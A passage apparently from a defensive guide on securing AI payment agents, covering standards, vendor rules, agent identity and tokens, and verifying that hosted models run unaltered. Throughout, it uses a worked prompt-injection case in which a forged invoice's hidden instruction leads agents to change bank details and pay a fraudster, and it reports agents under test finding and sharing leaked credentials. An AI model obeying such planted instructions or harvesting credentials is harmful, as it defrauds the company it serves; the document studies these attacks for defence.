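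The standard covers AI systems in general, but one requirement bears directly on agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions on them must be limited to what it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk those permissions create. For the supplier-records agent, this would lead to much the same review as AC-6. The requirement is harder to apply when the coordinating agent has no permission to edit a bank record but can tell another agent to do it. A sensible reading would count the other agent's permissions as the coordinating agent's too.

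An ETSI standard is more likely to help the company with a European customer than with an American auditor. Neither the ETSI standard nor SP 800-53 replaces the other, but the company could meet many of ETSI's requirements with SP 800-53 controls it already has.

### The vendors' own rules

Several large vendors have published rules for agents that a company can apply without waiting for a standards body. Some of these rules are much more precise than others.

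Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the clearest test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule is based on the idea that a prompt injection attacker needs a way in, something worth taking and a way to act.

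The rule can fail if the company checks each agent separately, just as a review of each agent's permissions missed the route that the forged invoice took. The supplier-records agent and the payment agent appear to have only two properties each, because neither reads strangers' emails. The company has to treat outside text as untrustworthy wherever it travels, so an instruction that began in an email is still outside input when it reaches the supplier-records agent. By that count, the system as a whole has all three properties and needs supervision.

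In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) set out three principles: an agent should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. They recommend combining fixed rules outside the model with defences that use AI to judge whether a step looks dangerous. The principle about controllers applies directly to the forged invoice, because it requires the company to decide whose instructions the agent should follow. They leave each organisation to decide how much power to give an agent and the details of the records it keeps.

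*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts systems into four scopes by how independently they act. The scopes run from no agency, where a system follows a fixed path, to full agency, where it starts work on its own and acts without a person. Safeguards grow stricter with each scope. The payment agents need staff to release large payments, but an email arriving at night can start the invoice agent, and a payment below $5,000 can follow with nobody involved. The company should apply the full-agency safeguards to those smaller payments.

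The other vendors' advice is more general:

- At Microsoft, Charlie Bell (2025), then head of security, argued in *Beware of double agents* for containment, which means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do, and alignment, which means keeping it to its intended purpose.
- Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommended seven practices, including human approval for high-stakes actions and a reliable way to interrupt an agent. The paper is old by the standards of the field, and its authors presented the practices as a starting point.
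- Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives a default that is easy to copy. Its coding agent can read files without asking but needs permission before it changes code or systems, unless the user has granted standing permission.

All of these vendors sell models, agents or the software that controls them, so the company should treat their recommendations differently from their product claims. Limiting what the agent can do is sound advice whoever gives it, and the company can follow it with any vendor's tools. A claim that a product enforces the limit needs evidence, ideally from a test in which someone tries to get past it. Anthropic's description of its coding agent falls between the two. A customer can check the default in a few minutes, but that check doesn't show whether users read the permission requests before agreeing.

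### An illustrative overlay for the payment system

The six controls below are examples of what the company could write while it waits for IR 8605D. No standards body has reviewed them, and the values suit only this invented company.

| Control | Source | Change for the payment system | A test for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Moderate baseline, with new wording | One member of staff enters a change of bank details and another releases the first payment to the new account; an agent does neither | Try both steps from one person's account |
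| AC-6(9), logging of privileged functions | Moderate baseline, with guidance | Changes of bank details and payment orders count as privileged; the log names the email or person that started each request | Trace a sample of payments back to their origin |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Moderate baseline, with guidance | A new model version, a new tool or an edited instruction counts as a change | Pick a recent model update and ask for the earlier analysis |
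| SI-10(5), approved input formats | Added | The coordinating agent accepts only a known supplier, an amount and a due date from the invoice agent | Add a sentence to a report, which the system should reject |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Added | If the approval queue or the limit check fails, the payment system holds all unsent orders | Disconnect the queue in a test system |
| PAY-1, payment totals | New | Without staff approval, agents pay at most $20,000 an hour in total and $5,000 a week to one supplier | Submit three invoices of $1,900 from one supplier; the third should wait |

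Either AC-5 or SI-10(5) would block the route the forged invoice took. PAY-1 would slow fraud by another route. It would let the payment agent send only four payments of $4,900 an hour, so forty forged payments would take ten hours, even to forty different suppliers, and staff would probably notice.

The company has to try a limit on honest payments before enforcing it. Of its 400 payments a day, 300 are for $1,000 or less and 80 are between $1,000 and $5,000. Suppose the smaller ones average $400 and the larger ones $2,500:

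(300 × $400) + (80 × $2,500) = $320,000 a day

At $20,000 an hour, the agents need 16 hours to pay this much. If they run around the clock, the limit rarely delays anyone. If the company's bank accepts orders for only eight hours a day, half the money would be late, and the finance department would soon ask to remove the limit. The company would then have to raise the limit or have staff approve more payments.

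PAY-1 also exposes a gap in SP 800-53, which has many controls on who may take an action and on recording it, but lacks a limit on the total value of actions. Such limits are more familiar to banks than to computer security staff. NIST could usefully include one in IR 8605D, with blanks for the amount and the period.

### Turning requirements into rules that run

Most of the overlay has no effect until someone turns it into software, and the translation is harder than it looks. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 describe management duties and contain no rules that a computer could run. A company could therefore comply with a governance framework while its agents operate without any meaningful check on their actions. His remedy is to rewrite each requirement as a set of seven parts:

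κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here κ is the whole control. The table applies the other symbols to the company's rule on large payments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The payment agent |
| x | The kind of action | Sending a payment order |
| r | What the rule protects | The company's bank account |
| φ | The condition | The payment exceeds $5,000 |
| δ | The decision | Hold the order and ask staff |
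| ε | The evidence | A record of the invoice, the approver and the time |
| o | The owner of the rule | The head of finance |

Filling in the seven parts requires decisions that a sentence such as "staff approve large payments" leaves out, including who owns the rule and what evidence it should produce.

Koch then asks whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. Software can do this reliably when the harm must be prevented in advance, the relevant facts are visible before the action, and the condition is precise. It is poorly suited to rules that depend on social or ethical judgement. In his example of a purchasing agent, a €5,000 approval threshold and a list of approved vendors score high. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly scores low, and he assigns it to design choices, audits and human review. He places the software check where an agent's request to use a tool can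 still be stopped. At the payments company, that is just before an order goes to the bank.

The method is a useful design exercise, but Koch hasn't tested it on working systems, and he relied largely on public summaries of the ISO standards. Even the simplest rules in the overlay raise problems that his seven parts don't resolve.

To enforce the weekly limit of $5,000 for each supplier, the software has to remember earlier payments, because no single order shows the total. Suppose a supplier has received $3,000 this week and the payment agent submits two invoices for $1,900 at almost the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, each check gives a total of $4,900 and passes, and the supplier receives $6,800. A programmer would not see this problem from the wording of the rule, "at most $5,000 a week to one supplier". To prevent it, the payment system must set aside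 the first $1,900 before it checks the second order.

Software cannot observe other conditions directly. The company wants to know that a real supplier asked to change its bank details, but the software can only check that an employee recorded a phone call. If the employee called the number on the forged invoice, the fraudster would confirm the change and it would still pass the check. The company can improve the rule by requiring a number that was on file before the request arrived, but the check still depends on what the employee types in. Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether the enforceable rule keeps the meaning of the original requirement.

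Where a precise rule is impossible, a company can use another model to judge each action. Such checks help but miss some attacks. Koch cites research in which a system called ToolSafe reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average. At that rate, 14 of 40 hidden instructions that would otherwise have worked would still get through. Checking models also raise false alarms. Suppose a model catches 90% of forged payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one payment in 2,000 is forged. Among 2,000 payments, it would flag about 20 honest ones and have a 90% chance of flagging the forged one, so roughly one flag in 23 would be right. This company would get about four flags a day, which its staff could manage. A company with 40,000 payments a day would get about 400, and its staff might soon start to dismiss them unread.

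## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

If two agents both log in with the finance department's password, the payment system can't let one send $5,000 and the other send nothing, because it can't tell them apart. The system must also identify whose request an agent is carrying out. In the forged-invoice fraud, the supplier-records agent was the right agent to change a bank account, but the request came from a stranger.

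Authentication is proof that a caller is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation is the decision about what that caller may do. Standards for both have existed for years, but they were designed for employees and ordinary programs. Most current work on agents tries to extend them to delegation, in which a person or an agent grants another agent limited authority.

### Shared passwords and borrowed accounts

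If $4,900 goes to the wrong account, what the company can learn from its payment log depends on how the payment agent logged in.

| How the agent logged in | What the log shows | What nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| With the finance department's password | "Finance" paid $4,900 | Whether a person or an agent paid, and which one |
| With a clerk's account | The clerk paid $4,900 | Whether the clerk knew about it |
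| With its own account | The payment agent paid $4,900 | Who asked for the payment |
| With its own account, plus the identity of the person who asked | The payment agent paid $4,900 for the clerk | Whether the clerk meant this payment |

A clerk whose account made the payment could reasonably deny responsibility. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so they can't later deny it. Financial transactions depend on this ability. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a failure much like the company's, in which an attacker's prompt makes an invoice agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments under a shared technical account.

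Running an agent under an employee's login also gives it too much access. This happens when staff install agents on their own laptops. If a clerk can open the payroll file, so can an agent that uses the clerk's login.

API keys, the long passwords that programs use to call each other, have a similar weakness because anyone who copies a key can use it. NIST found that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can find them there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test found working credentials for the AI platform Hugging Face and shared access information while attacking it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

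Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity. When an agent does a task for one person, each request should carry both the agent's identity and that person's, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do.

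By this rule, the invoice agent should run as itself because it reads a mailbox for the whole business. The payment agent needs both arrangements. When a clerk asks for a payment, the request should carry the clerk's identity. When an overnight email triggers a payment, no clerk is involved, so the company has to decide whose authority the agent is using. The head of finance, who owns the payment rule, is a sensible choice. Attaching the name of whichever clerk last logged in would be wrong.

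### NIST's project on agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. The company faces the last problem whenever it tells the coordinating agent to "get the suppliers paid".

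Booth and colleagues suggested possible demonstrations in office work, security and software development, none of which involves paying anyone. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. But they were also interested in tracking where prompts and data come from, so that a system can consider their origin before it allows an action. That would help directly with the forged invoice, because a login can't show that a request to change a bank account began in a stranger's email.

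Commenters on the paper disagreed about whether to write new standards for agents or adapt the old ones, but more of them favoured adapting, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference covered by Biometric Update. The project has since added consumer uses. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites further feedback, with no fixed deadline.

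The August post drew on those comments to list bad habits that organisations were repeating with agents: shared logins, long-lived keys, overly broad access and heavy reliance on human approval. NIST compared constant permission requests to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. Some model providers are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of intended actions. A clerk could similarly approve a batch of twelve invoices once, provided the payment system rejects any others.

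### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as a group, and the table applies that summary to the company.

| What the tenets ask for | What it means for the payment agents |
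|---|---|
| Every agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Four agents have four identities, and none uses a clerk's login |
| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | A temporary helper that the coordinating agent creates also has a named human owner |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | Permission to pay an invoice ends when the payment is made |
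| People become involved when the stakes rise | Staff release payments above $5,000 |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The payment system, not the model, accepts or rejects each order |
| The agent cannot alter the record of its actions | The log sits where none of the four agents can write over it |

Separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do matters most for prompt injection. A model that has read a hidden instruction in an invoice may try to pay a fraudster, and no login will prevent the attempt. Other software has to decide whether the payment goes through, using rules that the invoice's text cannot change. If the payment system relied on the model to judge whether a payment was permitted, the hidden instruction could lead the model to approve it.

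NIST also wants access decisions to be deterministic. An assessor can test this by sending an order for $9,800 several times and checking that the system always rejects it. Rejected orders are worth keeping in the log, because an agent that suddenly tries to exceed its limit may have read something malicious.

No single tenet stops a confused deputy attack such as the forged invoice. Biometric Update reports that NIST combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions to address it. Organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment and the tools it can use. This flexibility makes sense for principles, but it gives the company no number or time limit that an auditor could check.

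NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to use them in demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The guide should be much more useful to the company than the tenets because it will include details of how to build the systems.

### How an agent proves its identity

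The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives running programs identities that they can prove by cryptography. SPIRE is a working implementation. The company could use them in four steps:

1. An administrator registers the payment agent's program and describes how to recognise it, for example by its container and the machine it runs on.
2. When the program starts, SPIRE checks these properties.
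3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate containing the agent's name. The program holds a matching secret key.
4. When the agent contacts another service, it uses the key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires.

Nobody has to store a permanent password in a file. A copied certificate is useless without its key, and both soon expire.

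SPIFFE identifies programs, so the company has to run its agents as separate programs. If one program runs all four, they may share a certificate, in which case the payment system can't tell them apart, as with a single finance account. The certificate also doesn't show that an agent's judgement is sound, because an agent keeps the same valid identity after reading a malicious invoice. Checking that the program contains the intended model requires attestation.

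Identities also need an end date. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, found agents different enough from people to need a separate risk framework. The framework's risks include identities that remain after an agent is retired, and "identity drift", in which an agent becomes more capable but keeps the authority set for an earlier version. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), another standard that NIST is considering, can create and remove accounts across several systems. It can't determine when an agent has become too capable for its permissions, so the company should repeat its privilege review whenever the vendor changes the model.

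### Tokens that carry limited authority

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to another service. An authorisation server issues a token, a digitally signed pass, which the service checks before it acts. A person who lets a calendar app read their email without giving it their password has probably used OAuth.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a secret key. The caller must sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

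The permissions in a token are called its scope. Scopes are often as broad as "payments", which would cover a payment of $3 or $3 million. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) let a token describe an action in detail, such as one payment of $3,200 against a particular invoice.

For delegation, the company would use OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693). An agent sends the authorisation server the token it has received, with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new one. The new token can show both the person whose authority the agent uses, called the subject, and the agent using it, called the actor. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this to impersonation, where the agent appears to be the person. It also requires that the scope never exceed what the delegating person may do, and recommends narrowing it at each step.

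### One payment, step by step

Suppose a clerk asks the coordinating agent to pay a batch of twelve invoices, including one for $3,200 from a supplier already on file. The company's authorisation server issues every token in the chain. The scopes and times below are invented.

| Step | People and agents in the token | What it allows | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk to coordinating agent | Subject: clerk. Actor: coordinating agent | Arrange payment of the twelve invoices | 30 minutes |
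| Coordinating agent to payment agent | Subject: clerk. Actor: coordinating agent | Request one payment of $3,200 for the stated invoice | 5 minutes |
| Payment agent to payment system | Subject: clerk. Actor: payment agent. Earlier actor: coordinating agent | Pay $3,200 once to the supplier's account on file | 60 seconds |

The clerk logs in and approves the batch, and the authorisation server issues the token for the coordinating agent. That agent exchanges it for a narrower one, addressed to the payment agent. The payment agent then exchanges that token for one the payment system will accept. If the payment agent instead forwarded the token it had received, the payment system should reject it because it is addressed to the payment agent. Thakker warned in Help Net Security that forwarding a caller's token creates an opportunity to steal it at every step.

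Before the payment system sends an order to the bank, it checks that:

- the authorisation server signed the token and addressed it to the payment system;
- the token has not expired, and nobody has used it before;
- the caller holds the secret key tied to the token;
- the actor is the payment agent;
- the invoice, amount and account match those in the token;
- the order stays within the company's limits, including $20,000 an hour.

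The payment system shouldn't rely on the earlier actor when deciding whether to pay. RFC 8693 says earlier actors are listed for information only, and access should depend on the token's main contents and the current actor. If the company wants the payment agent to act only at the coordinating agent's request, its authorisation server has to enforce this before issuing the last token.

Short, specific tokens greatly reduce what a thief can gain. Someone who stole the last token and its key within the 60 seconds could only pay the supplier what the company already owes. A token that allowed any payment for eight hours would expose as much as:

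8 × $20,000 = $160,000

They also make cancellation faster. If the clerk notices a mistake ten minutes after approving the batch, the authorisation server can refuse further exchanges, and any token already issued for the payment system expires within a minute. If the payment system had accepted the clerk's original token directly, and checked only its signature and expiry time, payments could have continued for another 20 minutes. But the company depends more on its authorisation server, since no agent can pay anyone while it is down.

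The chain would also have stopped the forged invoice, but only if the company had changed the permissions of the supplier-records agent. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises for someone else. In the company's original design, the supplier-records agent has its own right to edit any bank account, so it needs only an instruction from the coordinating agent. If it could edit an account only with a token that came from an authorised employee, the coordinating agent would have to request one. The server would refuse the request because the clerk approved paying invoices, not changing bank details.

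This doesn't protect against misuse of authority the clerk did grant. If a genuine supplier inflates an invoice from $1,800 to $3,200 and the clerk approves the batch without looking, every token will still be valid.

The last transfer leaves the chain, because the bank receives a payment order under the company's own banking credential and probably has no field for the clerk or either agent. The payment system should therefore store the token's details next to the bank's reference number, or staff won't be able to connect the two later.

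### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The company could buy a connection between the agents and the payment system rather than write its own. The purchased connection might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to find and call tools. Booth and colleagues explain that MCP handles authorisation by following OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the older OAuth standard.

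If an agent calls a protected tool without a token, the tool's server refuses the call and directs the agent to the authorisation server. The agent obtains a token there and tries again. MCP's June 2025 specification requires the tool's server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it to pass them on to another service. These rules close the forwarding weakness described above.

But the same specification makes authorisation optional, so a product can support MCP without checking who is calling. Its OAuth rules cover tools that an agent reaches over the web, while a tool on the same computer takes its credentials from its environment, which may include the permanent keys that NIST warns about. The tool's developer also decides what each permission means. If a payment tool offers only a "payments" scope, the $5,000 limit has to be enforced some other way.

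MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, which the protocol calls elicitation. This is useful when an invoice has no purchase order number. But a hostile tool could ask the clerk for a password, and the clerk might assume that the company's own agent needs it. NIST notes that MCP warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. The company should also tell staff that no agent will ever ask for a password.

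Some companies put a proxy between agents and tools. The proxy adds the credential to each outgoing request, so the agents never see it. Thakker told Help Net Security that when a service accepts only permanent keys, a proxy is the only way to keep the key from the agent. He also said that a proxy that adds credentials to every request will do so for a hijacked agent, and that agents sharing one credential behind it look identical in the logs. The payment company's proxy would have to identify the agent and check the order before adding a credential.

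### Where IETF work has reached

The IETF, which maintains OAuth, is developing several additions to it that are relevant to agents. In August 2026, NIST described these as emerging or still exploratory, so two products may implement them differently.

Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) builds on existing ways to identify programs and aims to make those identities work across several systems. This would help if the payment agent and the payment system ran on different cloud providers.

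Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an original request through a whole chain of calls and narrow the authority along the way. In the worked example, they could carry the invoice and the clerk's identity together without a custom arrangement. The draft covers systems within one trusted domain, usually one organisation.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is for separate applications that trust the same sign-in service. A company's sign-in service could confirm the identities of a clerk and an agent to an outside accounting application, which would then issue its own token. The clerk wouldn't have to approve another connection, and the company could decide centrally which applications its agents may reach.

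### When an agent delegates to another company

Suppose the payment agent asks a foreign-exchange firm's agent to convert $3,200 and pay a supplier in Poland. The firm didn't issue the company's token and has no reason to trust it unless the two businesses made an arrangement beforehand. Even if the firm can verify the signature, its software may support only a general permission to make payments, not a limit such as "once, to the account on file".

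The firm then gives its own agent a new token. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the new token have a narrower scope than the old one, but the company can't see whether it does, or whether the firm's agent passes the job to a third business. If the clerk cancels, the company's authorisation server can stop issuing tokens, but it can't withdraw one that the firm has issued. An investigator would need logs from both the company and the firm, which might use different names for the same payment.

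OAuth token exchange can work between companies that have agreed to trust each other's servers. The identity assertion grant may also help if the firm already accepts logins from the company's sign-in service. Neither lets the company control what happens after the firm accepts the request.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways for a company to deal with outside agents. The company can register each agent in advance, which provides strong assurance but takes time, or it can check signed, short-lived claims with each request. For unknown agents, the coalition recommends cautious defaults such as read-only access. A supplier's agent could then check when the company will pay an invoice but couldn't request a change of bank details.

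When the company sends work out, the coalition advises it, at minimum, to limit the scope and duration of the authority it delegates. The company should authorize the foreign-exchange firm to make one payment of $3,200 by a stated time, and preferably give it access to only that much money. If the company puts just $3,200 in a separate account, it can't lose more than that through the account, whatever the firm's agent does. Banks and contracts can enforce such a limit today, although no token can.

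### Two industry views of the gap

The Coalition for Secure AI treats agent identity largely as an extension of systems that companies already own. Several of the nine principles in its paper use "must", which makes them easier to assess than NIST's tenets as Biometric Update describes them. For example, a company must check permissions at every step and at the final tool, and be able to reconstruct which agents existed and what they did. The paper puts financial operations by capable agents in its highest-risk class, for which it requires short-lived identities, token exchange, continuous checks and human involvement.

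The paper is less clear about what counts as one agent. Its principles recommend an identity for each running copy, but a later passage recommends an identity that lasts for the agent's whole life. The company can satisfy both by giving the payment agent a permanent name and each running copy its own short-lived certificate. Without separate certificates, two copies could submit the same invoice and the log wouldn't show which one had paid it.

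The OpenID Foundation (2026) is more cautious in its filing to NIST. It says people and agents expect more detailed answers from identity systems than organisations' current systems can give. An agent may need to check whether it can pay a particular supplier $3,200 on a particular clerk's behalf, while the company's identity system records only that the agent belongs to the "finance" group. The foundation's 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, similarly finds that current frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios but treats delegated authority as one of the complex long-term questions.

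The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the technology organisations can rely on. The coalition describes a sound design, but the foundation's account is probably closer to what the company will find when it examines its own identity system. NIST's admission about the tenets also supports the foundation's view. Neither document measures how much fraud the recommended controls would prevent.

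### What the company can use now

NIST says organisations can already create tokens that are specific, temporary and limited to one service, and that many vendors are building registries and delegation tools for agents. A product may not support a standard even if it has been published, so the last column below is a guide to what the company should ask for.

| Part | Latest known status | What the company should do |
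|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | In common products | Replace shared logins now |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Published framework with working software | Use for agents that run on the company's own servers or in its cloud |
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange and DPoP | Final standards | Ask the identity vendor to demonstrate all three together |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Final standard | Use for amounts and invoices if both servers support it; otherwise keep limits in the payment system |
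| MCP authorisation | Part of the protocol, but optional; follows a draft of OAuth 2.1 | Require it in purchasing terms |
| WIMSE, Transaction Tokens and the identity assertion grant | IETF work in progress | Try only where the company can replace them later |
| Agent credentials tied to a consumer's identity, from the FIDO Alliance | Early work | Wait |
| NIST practice guide | Planned, with no known date | Compare its example systems with the company's when it appears |

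In an afternoon, the company can test a vendor's claim to support safe delegation by taking a token that allows one payment of $3,200 and trying to exchange it at the authorisation server for a token that allows $4,900. If the server issues the second token, the agents can increase their own authority, and the rest of the chain offers little protection.

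## Verifying that the intended model ran unaltered

The payment agent's certificate proves which program sent an order, but not which model chose the payment. Companies often rent a model over the internet. They send the model's name with some text and get text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the advertised model wrote the answer. A provider can save money by instead running a smaller model, an older version or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

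After a switch like this, the company's check of 300 invoices would also no longer apply, because it covered only the model that read them. Suppose a hosting firm runs the invoice agent's model for the company, and the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training).

### What inference integrity covers

Inference integrity is assurance that an output came from the stated model and settings, run on the stated input without alteration. It doesn't guarantee accuracy or confidentiality. The right model can still misread a blurred $1,800 as $4,800, and a host could run the right model and sell copies of the invoices. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection. The forged invoice would pass every check described below, because the intended model read exactly what the fraudster sent.

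"Inference integrity" doesn't seem to have a standard definition from NIST, ISO, the IETF or ETSI. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) treats violation of integrity as an attacker's goal, but a definition based on attackers would leave out ordinary faults. The company's contract should therefore specify what it is buying, including the model's version, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and any instructions the host adds to each request. Otherwise the host could argue that a quantised copy is the same model.

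### Evidence of altered models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services for four Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services gave detectably different answers. Some services' answers differed from those of Meta's weights by more than a different model's would have.

Differences can also affect how a model uses tools, which matters more for agents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model. Some hosts' versions of that model were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on rough measures of tool calling.

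The worst results come from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined this market. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarises its findings: about 45.8% of the services failed an identity check, and one that claimed to sell GPT-5 appeared to be serving GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A finance department that buys from an established host faces much less risk of outright fraud than these figures suggest, but it could still get a quantised copy.

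Inference integrity can also fail without anyone trying to cheat. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Karvonen and colleagues describe another bug that stopped the software from choosing the most likely next words. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors.

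One of the bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). *Anthropic status* also quotes Anthropic's denial that it lowered quality to cope with demand. The cause matters little to a customer, because an invoice agent with such a fault could misread amounts for a month while the provider believed it was serving the right model.

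### Signed model files

A company that runs a model on its own server can start by checking the model file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format and size.

The developer's copy of the tool calculates and signs a hash of the model's files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The company's copy recalculates the hash before loading the model and checks it against the signature. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that whoever checks a signature has to state whose it should be. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a file and the signature would pass as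 valid for the attacker's own identity.

OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the one that deploys it, so the file changes hands at least once. Signing is useful for that transfer and is fairly mature. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's catalogue of models is adopting it. The Coalition for Secure AI has approved a paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), on extending signatures towards tamper-proof records about models. An assessor can test the control by changing one byte in a copy of the model and trying to load the altered copy.

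A valid signature can't show that a model is safe, because a developer who trained it on poisoned data would still sign it. Quantising a model creates new files, which need a signature from whoever made them. For the company's hosted invoice agent, the bigger problem is that the host can download the correct file, verify it and then answer requests with another model.

### Attested hardware

Attestation is signed evidence of the code running on a machine and the state it is in. It tries to connect the approved file to the running server, usually with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The process has four steps:

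1. The hardware and early software measure the server by calculating hashes of the programs it loads. For this purpose, the measurements have to include the model's weights.
2. The company sends the server a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurements with a protected key, which produces a "quote". The random number stops the host from reusing an old quote.
3. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
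4. If everything matches, the company's key server releases the key that decrypts the invoices. A server running other software can't read them.

The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, RFC 9334, defines the terms used in attestation. The server is the attester, the quote is its evidence, and the company that relies on the verifier's result is the relying party. The document is informational, so it helps products from different vendors work together but sets no requirements for hosts.

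NVIDIA sells data-centre chips that support this process, and the company could ask a cloud provider for them. The chip's report covers only its firmware and configuration, so other protected software has to measure the weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute goes further by publishing its server software in a public log. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose measurements match the log. But Apple built the system for features on its own devices, so the company can't use it to verify its invoice agent.

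*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that attested hardware is the most robust defence against a host that substitutes models in software. According to the paper, this defence needs open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of approved models. Without approved hashes to compare against, an attestation quote can't show whether the server is running the intended model. Providing these hashes is easier for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

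The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors by measuring their timing or power use, or by attaching equipment to a server's memory. Someone who obtains the signing key this way can forge quotes for software that never ran. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws but often do not promise protection against physical attacks, which a host could carry out because it has physical access to its own servers. A host that only wants to save on computing costs probably would not go to this trouble, but a company that fears a determined attacker inside the host should not rely on attestation alone.

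Attestation also wouldn't necessarily have revealed Anthropic's bugs. If a provider approves faulty serving software, the software's measurements match the approved values and the attestation quote is valid. Someone has to check the model's answers to find a fault like that.

### Why an exact comparison fails

Running the same invoice through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the two answers is the obvious check, but the answers often differ even when the host is honest. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

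A machine that keeps only three significant digits can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 1,000 + 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is processing.

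Most of the differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which of two almost equally likely tokens (words or parts of words) the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the same input 1,000 times, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

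Engineers can remove much of this variation by keeping the chip, the software and the order of operations the same. That works inside one company, but hosts use different equipment, so a customer's check has to tolerate harmless rounding differences and still detect a different model.

### Recomputing an answer

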